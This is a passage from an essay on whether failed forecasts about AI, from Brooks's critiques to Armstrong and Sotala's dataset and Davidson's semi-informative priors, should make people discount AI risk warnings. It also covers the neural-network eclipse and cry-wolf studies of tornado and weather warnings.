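Some of the forecasts Brooks mocked in 1988 have since come true. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley had imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and Brooks concedes that we now have the first two. He also remembered a Stanford professor, Bernard Widrow, predicting in 1962 that people would soon converse with neural networks in English instead of programming. When Brooks reread the paper, he found that he had overstated the prediction, and that writing programs on request is now among the things language models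 do best. He still thinks both forecasts were unjustified when made. Widrow's planned machine, for example, had about 1,500 adjustable connections, and the job needed more than a billion times as many. That seems right, since a forecast can come true without its author having had good reason to make it. But more forecasts that once looked absurd come true as the years pass, and people who quote an old list of them may not have checked it.

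Brooks's own view of how far AI had to go has also aged badly. Brooks (2017) observed that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving AI. Nine years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In the same essay, Brooks quotes Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He gives the example of satellite navigation, which the US military repeatedly came close to cancelling before it became part of ordinary life. He thought AI would probably follow the same course, but much more slowly than others expected.

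James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, applies the argument to predictions of danger. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* he calls fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics". A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion. In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19, by Lewis's figure, killed seven million in three years.

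The pandemic is an odd choice because it arrived almost at once, even though the pundit got the number wrong. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts was a real threat to human existence. So by his own account, people have been right at least once to fear that a new technology could cause a catastrophe.

### Counting the forecasts

Brooks and Lewis chose their examples, whereas Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to count predictions. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

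Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median. If someone had predicted only a superintelligent machine, or one slightly below human level, he used that date without correcting it.

The predicted dates varied widely and were often 50 years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was roughly 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 forecasts labelled as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled as non-expert. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and a graph of how far ahead their dates had been was very similar to the graphs for expert and non-expert forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from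 the same biases as the old ones.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to expect this result. Research on expert judgement suggests that people get good at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback. Nobody who forecasts human-level AI has had feedback on whether their method works, because human-level AI has not arrived yet. Armstrong and Sotala rejected one popular explanation, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

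The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, where "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Brooks himself appeared in both groups. The authors agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong then divided the forecasts by what the people actually did:

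| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though the numbers are very small. Sotala (2016) replied in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the broader conclusion still holds, because experts contradict each other, many of their forecasts have failed, and the conditions for developing expertise are missing. I think he is right, but the most quotable finding, that an AI researcher's guess looks just like anybody else's, no longer holds.

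The sample has other problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* started from the same 95 forecasts, removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by one person, and statements that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing forecasts, which left 65. Some entries counted a whole survey as one prediction. One of these seems to have been the 1972 survey, so 67 computer scientists, most far more cautious than Simon, counted no more than a single magazine remark.

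People also choose whether to publish a forecast, and those who expect AI soon have more exciting news. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts (2015) also suspects a bias in who enters the field, because people who think AI is achievable are more likely to join it. These are good reasons to add some years to any published forecast, and probably the most useful thing a sceptic can take from the data.

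The resemblance between new forecasts and failed ones is much less useful. It shows that people in different decades tended to look a similar distance ahead, which is evidence about their habits. Someone who says "in 20 years" every year will be wrong for a long time and then right. A forecast made in 2012 that gave the most common answer comes due between 2027 and 2037, so as of December 2026 it has not yet failed. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* lists this resemblance among the complaints about AI forecasts that seem weak.

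The expected date for advanced AI has sometimes moved closer. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

If expert forecasts are worthless, their failure is also weak evidence about when AI will arrive. A forecaster who guesses at random will miss however close AI is, so the right response to a miss is to ignore the forecaster and return to whatever we believed before hearing the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala came close to this conclusion. They recommended much greater uncertainty about every AI date, which makes both very early and very late arrival more plausible.

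It is also hard to know in advance whose predictions to ignore. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged that the Dartmouth proposal should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable than the criticisms made by Dreyfus, an outsider, but the criticisms proved more reliable.

### How much one miss should count

How much a failed forecast should change our minds depends on how confident it was. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. When the United States sent Ukraine new kinds of weapons, some people warned that Russia might respond with a nuclear weapon. It didn't, and commentators said this proved the warnings wrong.

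Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of a nuclear response to each delivery, another gives 0%, and we start out thinking them equally likely. Three deliveries pass without a response. To update, we multiply each theory's starting probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale so that the two results add up to 100%.

- The 2% theory gave three quiet deliveries a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941. Half of that is 0.471.
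- The 0% theory gave them a probability of 1. Half of that is 0.5.
- The 2% theory's new share is 0.471 / (0.471 + 0.5), which is 48.5%.

So three "failed warnings" have lowered our confidence in the first theory from 50% to 48.5%. If the chance under that theory had been 90% each time, the probability of three quiet deliveries would have been only 0.001, and our confidence in it would have dropped from 50% to 0.1%. With the chance at 2%, a drop that large would take about 342 quiet deliveries.

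Simon made confident forecasts, so his misses count heavily against his theory of how intelligence works. A miss counts much less against a specialist who thought in 1972 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving within 50 years. For that person, its absence in 2022 was about as surprising as a coin landing tails. Saying "they were wrong before" about both forecasters ignores this difference in confidence.

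Alexander adds that once a confident forecaster is discredited, we should return to the estimate we had before the forecast, not lower it further. If a pundit predicted that Fidel Castro would die in a given year and Castro survived, the sensible estimate of his chance of dying the next year was still the one in the actuarial tables for a man his age.

### Seventy years without human-level AI

The same reasoning applies to the whole history of the field. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that human-level AI had not yet arrived. He asks what that person should believe about AI timelines. The simplest version of his model treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

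Before the first trial, we need some estimate of that chance. Call it *f*. If *f* is 1/300, we can imagine that we have already watched 300 trials, of which one succeeded. Each real year of failure adds one more trial and no more successes. After *n* years of failure, our estimate of next year's chance is therefore

1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Davidson illustrates this with a traveller in an unfamiliar country who sees no rain for ten days. If she initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1/2, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she started at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because ten dry days are roughly what she expected.

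From 1956 to 2026 is 70 years. Here is how much those years should change the minds of people who started with different views:

| First-year chance | Next year's chance after 70 failures | Chance within ten years, as seen at the start | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 1/80 | 53% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
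| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The optimist who started at 1/10 has to cut that estimate to an eighth, while someone who started at 1/300 barely has to change theirs. The optimist's estimate is still higher, but by a factor of less than five instead of 30. A person who now thinks that human-level AI is very unlikely in the next decade can't have reached that conclusion from the failures alone, and must have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries. Davidson makes the same point about his own target year, 2036.

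The result depends almost entirely on *f*, and Davidson admits his arguments for choosing it are weak. He looked at how long other ambitious technologies took once a serious scientific field was trying to build them, how often inventions transform work and society, and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures (about one in 170 each year). He chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

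A sceptic can also question how quickly the estimate should fall, because the formula assumes a particular spread of opinion about how hard AI is. Suppose someone in 1956 had thought that AI would be either quite easy or close to impossible. Early failures would have ruled out "easy", so they should have lowered that person's estimate faster. Davidson allows for this by starting the formula with less than one imaginary success. With a tenth of a success and a first-year chance of 1/300, 70 failures bring the estimate down to 1/1,000, instead of the 1/370 that one full success gives. He thinks this reaction is too strong, because nobody had good grounds for such a divided view. I find that persuasive for most people, but it may be unfair to Dreyfus, who had reasons to think that symbolic AI would soon stop progressing.

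### Why this is not a forecast

A chance of 1/370 would be a poor estimate for 2027. Davidson deliberately left out how close researchers are to human-level AI and how fast they are approaching it, which he says some people will consider the most important evidence. When he published the report, he thought this omission made the model's near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the day were nowhere near human level. In December 2026 it makes them too low. Someone coming out of isolation now would find programs that finish a day's skilled work on their own, and would give that far more weight than the number of years that had passed.

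A year of work by a few dozen researchers with the computers of 1960 was also a much smaller attempt than a year of work by today's industry. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest system. AI has been growing unusually fast, so a recent year contains more of these trials than it would in a typical field. His middle estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing. His overall estimate was about 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

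A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that there was never a clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate, and called the whole approach "useless". The approach isn't worth much for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The years since 1956 have not been separate trials with a fixed chance of success, and AI may need several advances in a row. Davidson tested models with several steps and found that after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, but he tested only a few such models.

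The model works better as a reply to people who reason only from failure. Like Davidson's isolated observer, they treat the past as a series of failed attempts and have no other information to work from. Even then, the failures justify a large drop in expectations only for someone who started out optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala give another reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from long runs of failure. They distinguish "grind", which is progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well but insight very badly. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not imminent, but thought any estimate of the date would need much wider margins of error than an estimate of grind. Mathematicians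 at least knew exactly what they had to prove. If human-level AI depends on new ideas, nobody can list them in advance, and 70 years without human-level AI are a poor guide to when those ideas will come.

### Dangers that grow and dangers that don't

So far, each uneventful trial has made the next one look a little safer, but sometimes it should make the next one look more dangerous. Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

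Suppose a drug is certain to become fatal at one of ten increasing doses, and each is equally likely to be the first fatal one. The first dose carries a risk of 1/10. A patient who survives it faces a risk of 1/9 at the second, and one who has survived eight doses faces a risk of 1/2 at the ninth. The risk from the next dose therefore rises as the doctor's record of "false alarms" gets longer.

Unlike in Davidson's model, here we know there is a limit and roughly where it must lie. Davidson lists the inability to use such knowledge as a weakness of his framework.

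Alexander contrasts the drug with an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes this outcome more likely from one election to the next, so when Penny keeps giving high probabilities and nothing happens, we should stop trusting her. He thinks AI is like the drug because it becomes more powerful over time, and he would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. People who warn about each new generation of AI are checking whether it has reached the threshold, so each warning can be reasonable even if all but the last are wrong.

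I think his claim about capability is well supported, but his step from capability to harm is less secure. A drug acts on a body that stays the same from one dose to the next, whereas societies may build defences as AI improves, in which case more capable AI need not mean a larger total risk. Lewis, who sees AI as one more stage in the long history of automation, would presumably deny that AI has any equivalent of a fatal dose. Counting past warnings can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how AI works and how people respond to it. The drug example does refute the argument that a system must be safe because the last one was.

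### Coffee, halibut and chain reactions

In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responds to someone who made the simplest form of the argument, that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. He compares this "coffeepocalypse" argument to saying that because a foolish person once thought halibut weren't fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

He tries to find a better version of the argument, in which the coffee story may be meant to remind us of many other panics that came to nothing. But people have also often worried too little, as they did about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. To use the panics as a guide, we would have to know that they are more common than the ignored warnings, and hardly anybody has tried to find out. Lewis's list has the same problem, because he picked forecasts of disaster that failed, and a list of disasters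 that people failed to forecast would be just as easy to write.

Alexander then notices that his own side uses the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, often mentions that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of using nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against overconfidence. But one scientist's mistake about atoms is no better evidence about AI than one king's mistake about coffee. At most, it refutes the few people who claim to be absolutely certain.

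Some of his readers, in replies also on Astral Codex Ten, defended a more careful version of the coffee argument. One suggested that people are really following the rule that most threats don't materialise when the person announcing them gains from being believed. This is a decent rule, and we have it because of con artists. But it is hard to apply to AI, because people can gain money and attention from both alarm and reassurance.

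Another reader pointed out that people remember successful warnings as mistakes. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong, many people decided the problem had never been real. Counting such cases as false alarms makes the record of past warnings look worse than it was. But a third reader recalled that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing about the bug and mostly escaped trouble anyway. Some of the fear may have been excessive, and we can't know how much without seeing what would have happened if nobody had acted.

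### Warnings without dates

When critics say that people who fear AI have "cried wolf", they imply that several predicted AI catastrophes never happened. One writer who shares the fear asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody sent one that met the writer's standard. This was a weak test, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer.

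People mostly sent demands for regulation instead. In 2023, for example, a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for AI systems trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, when companies had already released larger systems without disaster. The writer thought this threshold was a mistake, but pointed out that asking for precautions is different from predicting a catastrophe. Others mentioned GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back as too dangerous. OpenAI had been worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not the end of the world.

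Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of failed forecasts, includes at least one better candidate, a 1993 statement by the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." The first prediction had failed by 2023. The second gave no date beyond "shortly after", and the end of the human era could mean several things besides a catastrophe. Still, it would be wrong to say that nobody has ever made such a prediction.

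Most warnings about AI are vaguer than Vinge's, and critics object to that vagueness too. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on these grounds for their book, which argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. The three critics run an AI company, so they aren't neutral. Brooks similarly wrote in 2017 that if we imagine a future technology so far beyond our own that we can't say what its limits are, it might as well be magic, and no evidence can count against claims about it.

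This is a fair objection to anyone who is very confident. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, so a quiet year can't count for or against him. His claim may still be true, but people have to judge it on its reasoning because it has no track record.

A critic also can't combine this objection with the one that began this section and call the same warning both wrong and untestable. A warning with no date has not failed yet, so it doesn't belong on a list of failures.

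A prediction with a date or a probability can still be hard to test. A 2% chance of catastrophe each year is a definite claim, but it would take centuries without a catastrophe to discredit it. The writer who searched Twitter proposed a stricter test, saying that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that people like the writer cried wolf. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a quicker test, in which forecasters also predict what AI will do in the next year or two, so that other people can check the forecasters' understanding of the subject before the large prediction falls due.

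## Whether disappointment makes people stop listening

People could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a failed forecast should change their minds, but hardly anyone does. After several failed forecasts, people may become much more dismissive than the evidence justifies, or they may barely react. AI researchers, who see the work up close, may react differently from the public, who mostly hear about it secondhand. Experts who still believe there is a danger may keep quiet if they expect to be blamed for being wrong.

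### Neural networks disappear from the textbooks

Neural networks are the clearest case of AI researchers dismissing an idea after a disappointment. They were a respectable part of the field in the 1950s. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and the US military paid for Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images by adjusting its weights until its outputs fitted the training examples. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy.

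Minsky and Seymour Papert helped end this with a 1969 book about what such machines could not learn. A network with one layer of weights multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above some threshold. Suppose a network with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* has to output yes when exactly one of two switches is on.

- With both switches off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
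- With only one switch on, the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the network wrongly answers yes when both switches are on.

Training can't get round this, but an extra layer of units between input and output can. One unit can detect that at least one switch is on, and another can detect that both are on and cancel the "yes" answer. Researchers then had to work out how to train the extra layer. When many paths connect an input to an output, a wrong answer doesn't show which weights caused it. Backpropagation solves this, but it gained wide attention only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in *Nature*.

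By then textbooks had dropped neural networks. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used, by Patrick Winston, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two areas they now dominate. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became its main rival, gave them two sentences. She wrote that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had "met with any degree of success", so she would not discuss the approach further. *Neurons spike back*, by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, says the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" these techniques for a long time.

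### How reasonable the exclusion was

Rich had a fair case about results. She wrote three years before the *Nature* paper, and even after it, backpropagation needed far more computing power and training data than most researchers had. Bell Labs began working on reading handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, but its technology did not reach commercial cheque-reading machines until 1996. Later still, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt advised in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that getting as large a training set as possible mattered most. Someone who believed in neural networks in 1983 could not have built anything like today's systems.

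Leaving neural networks out of a textbook is harder to justify. Minsky and Papert's result was about networks with one layer of weights, so it was a weak reason to give up on deeper ones. The textbook authors also held symbolic AI to a lower standard. Haigh writes that their books mostly described specialised programs in detail, few of which anyone ever applied beyond carefully chosen demonstrations. Much of Rich's book covered approaches that had failed to produce practical results.

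The exclusion also lasted after the reasons for it had weakened. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that neural networks and symbolic AI were both out of fashion by the 1990s because they seemed to have failed. Haigh remembers more excitement about neural networks in the mid-1990s, but he cites the journalist Cade Metz's finding that they stayed marginal until the 2010s.

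Students who learned AI from these textbooks had not experienced the earlier disappointment with neural networks. Haigh studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s from a later edition of Winston's book. In 1994 he helped write a profile of the university's AI group, whose professor, David Brée, described neural nets as the most recent of AI's few "islands of success". Haigh was startled when he reread the profile, because he had since learned that neural nets were as old as the field. The textbooks had left out both neural networks and their failures, so his generation could think the idea was new. This may have made it easier for them to try it again.

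Disappointment was only one cause of the exclusion. Simon and Newell were promoting a rival theory, that brains and computers are both machines for processing symbols. By the mid-1970s Rosenblatt was no longer alive to reply. Supporters of symbolic AI ran the best-funded laboratories, and they and their former students wrote the textbooks. They would have had reasons to keep a competitor out even if the perceptron had performed better.

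The dismissal was also never complete. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whom Haigh cites, argues that pattern recognition always had its own research community, much of it in engineering schools. Rumelhart worked in psychology. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. These researchers could continue their work without the approval of the leading AI laboratories.

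In 2009 Hinton started a summer project on speech recognition at Microsoft. Within months, he and two graduate students matched a system that a very large company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computing, and easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years.

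The researchers who dropped neural networks therefore made a defensible judgement about the results available at the time, but they treated it as settled too early and took too long to revisit it. Their neglect probably delayed the revival of neural networks by some years, though it is hard to say how many because the shortage of data and computing power would have held it back anyway.

### Room for other ideas

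Loss of faith can also help a field. Haigh argues that AI became more varied after the expert-systems boom because "loss of faith in formerly dominant approaches created space for new ideas". Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and then fell until about 1999. By the time it recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were spread across about a dozen conferences instead of concentrated in two general ones.

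Rodney Brooks, who thought traditional AI had stalled, took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. Earlier robots had built a detailed internal model of the world and used it to plan their actions. Brooks preferred robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, as insects do. By the early 2000s, a company he had founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent a program's beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Stuart Russell says leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps adopted probabilistic methods within a few years.

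Haigh is probably right about how these ideas spread, but the loss of faith cannot explain where they came from. Pearl was already working on his networks in the mid-1980s, at the height of the boom. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s. It gave up on writing down the rules of language and instead calculated how likely each word was to follow another, using 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its defense in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. By about 1992, computers had become much cheaper and statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most language research. Lower computer prices may have led as many researchers to switch as disappointment did.

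People outside the field saw less of this. Haigh found that mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books had dropped by more than two-thirds from their peak by 2010 and were still becoming rarer. No AI researcher won a Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. So outside interest was near its lowest just before AlexNet, which fits the four-claim argument well.

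Part of this decline was only a change of name. Companies went on selling rule-based software as "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred to call their work machine learning. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but Haigh reports that few were interested. Someone who ignored "AI" in 2010 might still have followed the same research under another name, but legislators and members of the public probably wouldn't have known to look for it.

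### False alarms and tornadoes

In experiments described in a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. Each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Researchers have since looked for this cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, and most evidence on how the public responds to repeated disappointment comes from weather warnings.

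Tornado warnings are useful for studying whether false alarms make people stop listening, because about three-quarters of American warnings are not followed by a tornado. This share, which forecasters call the false-alarm ratio, differs from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where it is high.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Holding other measured factors constant, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio, roughly the typical gap between a place and the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

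These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter only inferred from the casualties that people had stopped taking shelter, since nobody observed what the victims did. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people directly. Between 2008 and 2010, they completed 804 telephone interviews with households within weeks of 17 weather events, mostly tornadoes.

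Almost 65% of people surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). In most of these areas, more than half of all warnings were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual share of false warnings did not predict people's ratings, but it did predict whether households had taken protective action. The researchers estimated that households had about 18% lower odds of taking some protective action in areas where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher. Households without an emergency plan had less than half the odds of those with one.

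It is strange that false alarms would change people's behaviour if people don't notice how many there are, though they might get into the habit of ignoring warnings without keeping count. But everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio, so the study by Trainor and colleagues in effect compares 17 counties, and any other difference between them could explain the result. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and 31% of the people interviewed were over 65. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution".

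Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used a much larger sample of 4,162 people in four surveys across the southeastern United States. They found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action. As in the telephone study, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. This may be because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

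### What controlled experiments found

In an experiment, researchers can decide who gets false alarms, which makes differences in behaviour much easier to interpret. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the role of a company responsible for keeping a town's roads free of ice. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

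Most students also got advice from a computer program. The experimenters changed the number of false alarms by varying how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the results for the 354 students in the analysis. A compliance score of 1 in this table means that students decided just as they would have without the advice, and a higher score means they followed it more.

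| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The students who received the most false alarms trusted the advice least and followed it less than those in the middle two groups. Ignoring the advice was sometimes sensible, because at a 10% chance of freezing the expected penalty was only $500, and a student who ignored the warning usually saved money. But this group also made worse decisions overall, so its members were not rejecting only the bad advice.

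Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to compliance, and compliance fell sharply when they were cut to 53%, probably because the program had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Telling students the probability of freezing worked better, raising compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 at the 20% trigger. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers described the cry-wolf effect as moderate and called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

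*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a newer, larger experiment that recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom and did not rely on students. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants started with 500 points, worth £5, and could lose them all to extreme weather. They saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, one group had accurate forecasts, one had many false alarms and one had many missed alarms, meaning extreme weather without a warning. In the tenth season everyone's forecast was accurate, so any difference between the groups had to come from their experience of the earlier forecasts.

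| Forecasts in seasons 1 to 9 | Average offer in season 10 with a warning | Average offer in season 10 without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

In the false-alarm group, about 58% of warnings had been false, against 25% in the accurate group. The extra false alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. The warning itself still mattered far more, since people in the accurate group offered 160 points more when they received a warning than when they didn't. But every forecast in this experiment included a probability, and the road-salting results suggest that probabilities help people keep trusting warnings, so the false alarms might have had a larger effect without them.

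Driving experiments have given less consistent results. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* reports that drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for an emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true alarms. Receiving two false alarms had no worse an effect than receiving one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings from both the more reliable and the less reliable system.

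### Why the results differ

In the experiments, people found out straight away whether each warning had been right, but outside the laboratory they often don't. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was false. Of the people they interviewed, 41% defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35% as a warning given without good reason. Someone who sees a dark sky and hears that a tornado nearly formed may not feel misled. This may be why surveys find weaker effects than experiments, though it doesn't explain the high death rates.

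Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that comparisons between places are unreliable because places with many false alarms probably also differ in wealth, background risk and people's willingness to take chances. Such differences could create an apparent cry-wolf effect in one study and hide a real one in another. Their experiment and the road-salting one are therefore the best evidence on whether false alarms cause people to ignore warnings, and both suggest that the effect is real but fairly small.

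False alarms can discourage people from responding much more when they have little other information. Nautilus describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State below a 200-foot dam. In July 2020, a siren and a loudspeaker message told residents that the dam had failed. Terrified people jammed the roads, but a crew had set off the alarm by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably a mistake.

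False alarms can also work as practice. The director of Carnation's senior centre said the false alarms there had left the centre better prepared. After officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced an incoming missile in 2018, at least one person told researchers he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Sarah DeYoung, one of those researchers, says false alarms have made some communities less vigilant and others too vigilant.

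### Experts who expect blame

Experts may not warn the public about a risk even if the public would still listen. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 people and found that fear of blame makes people reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. One study asked 397 Americans to imagine that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. People told that their names would be public rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous.

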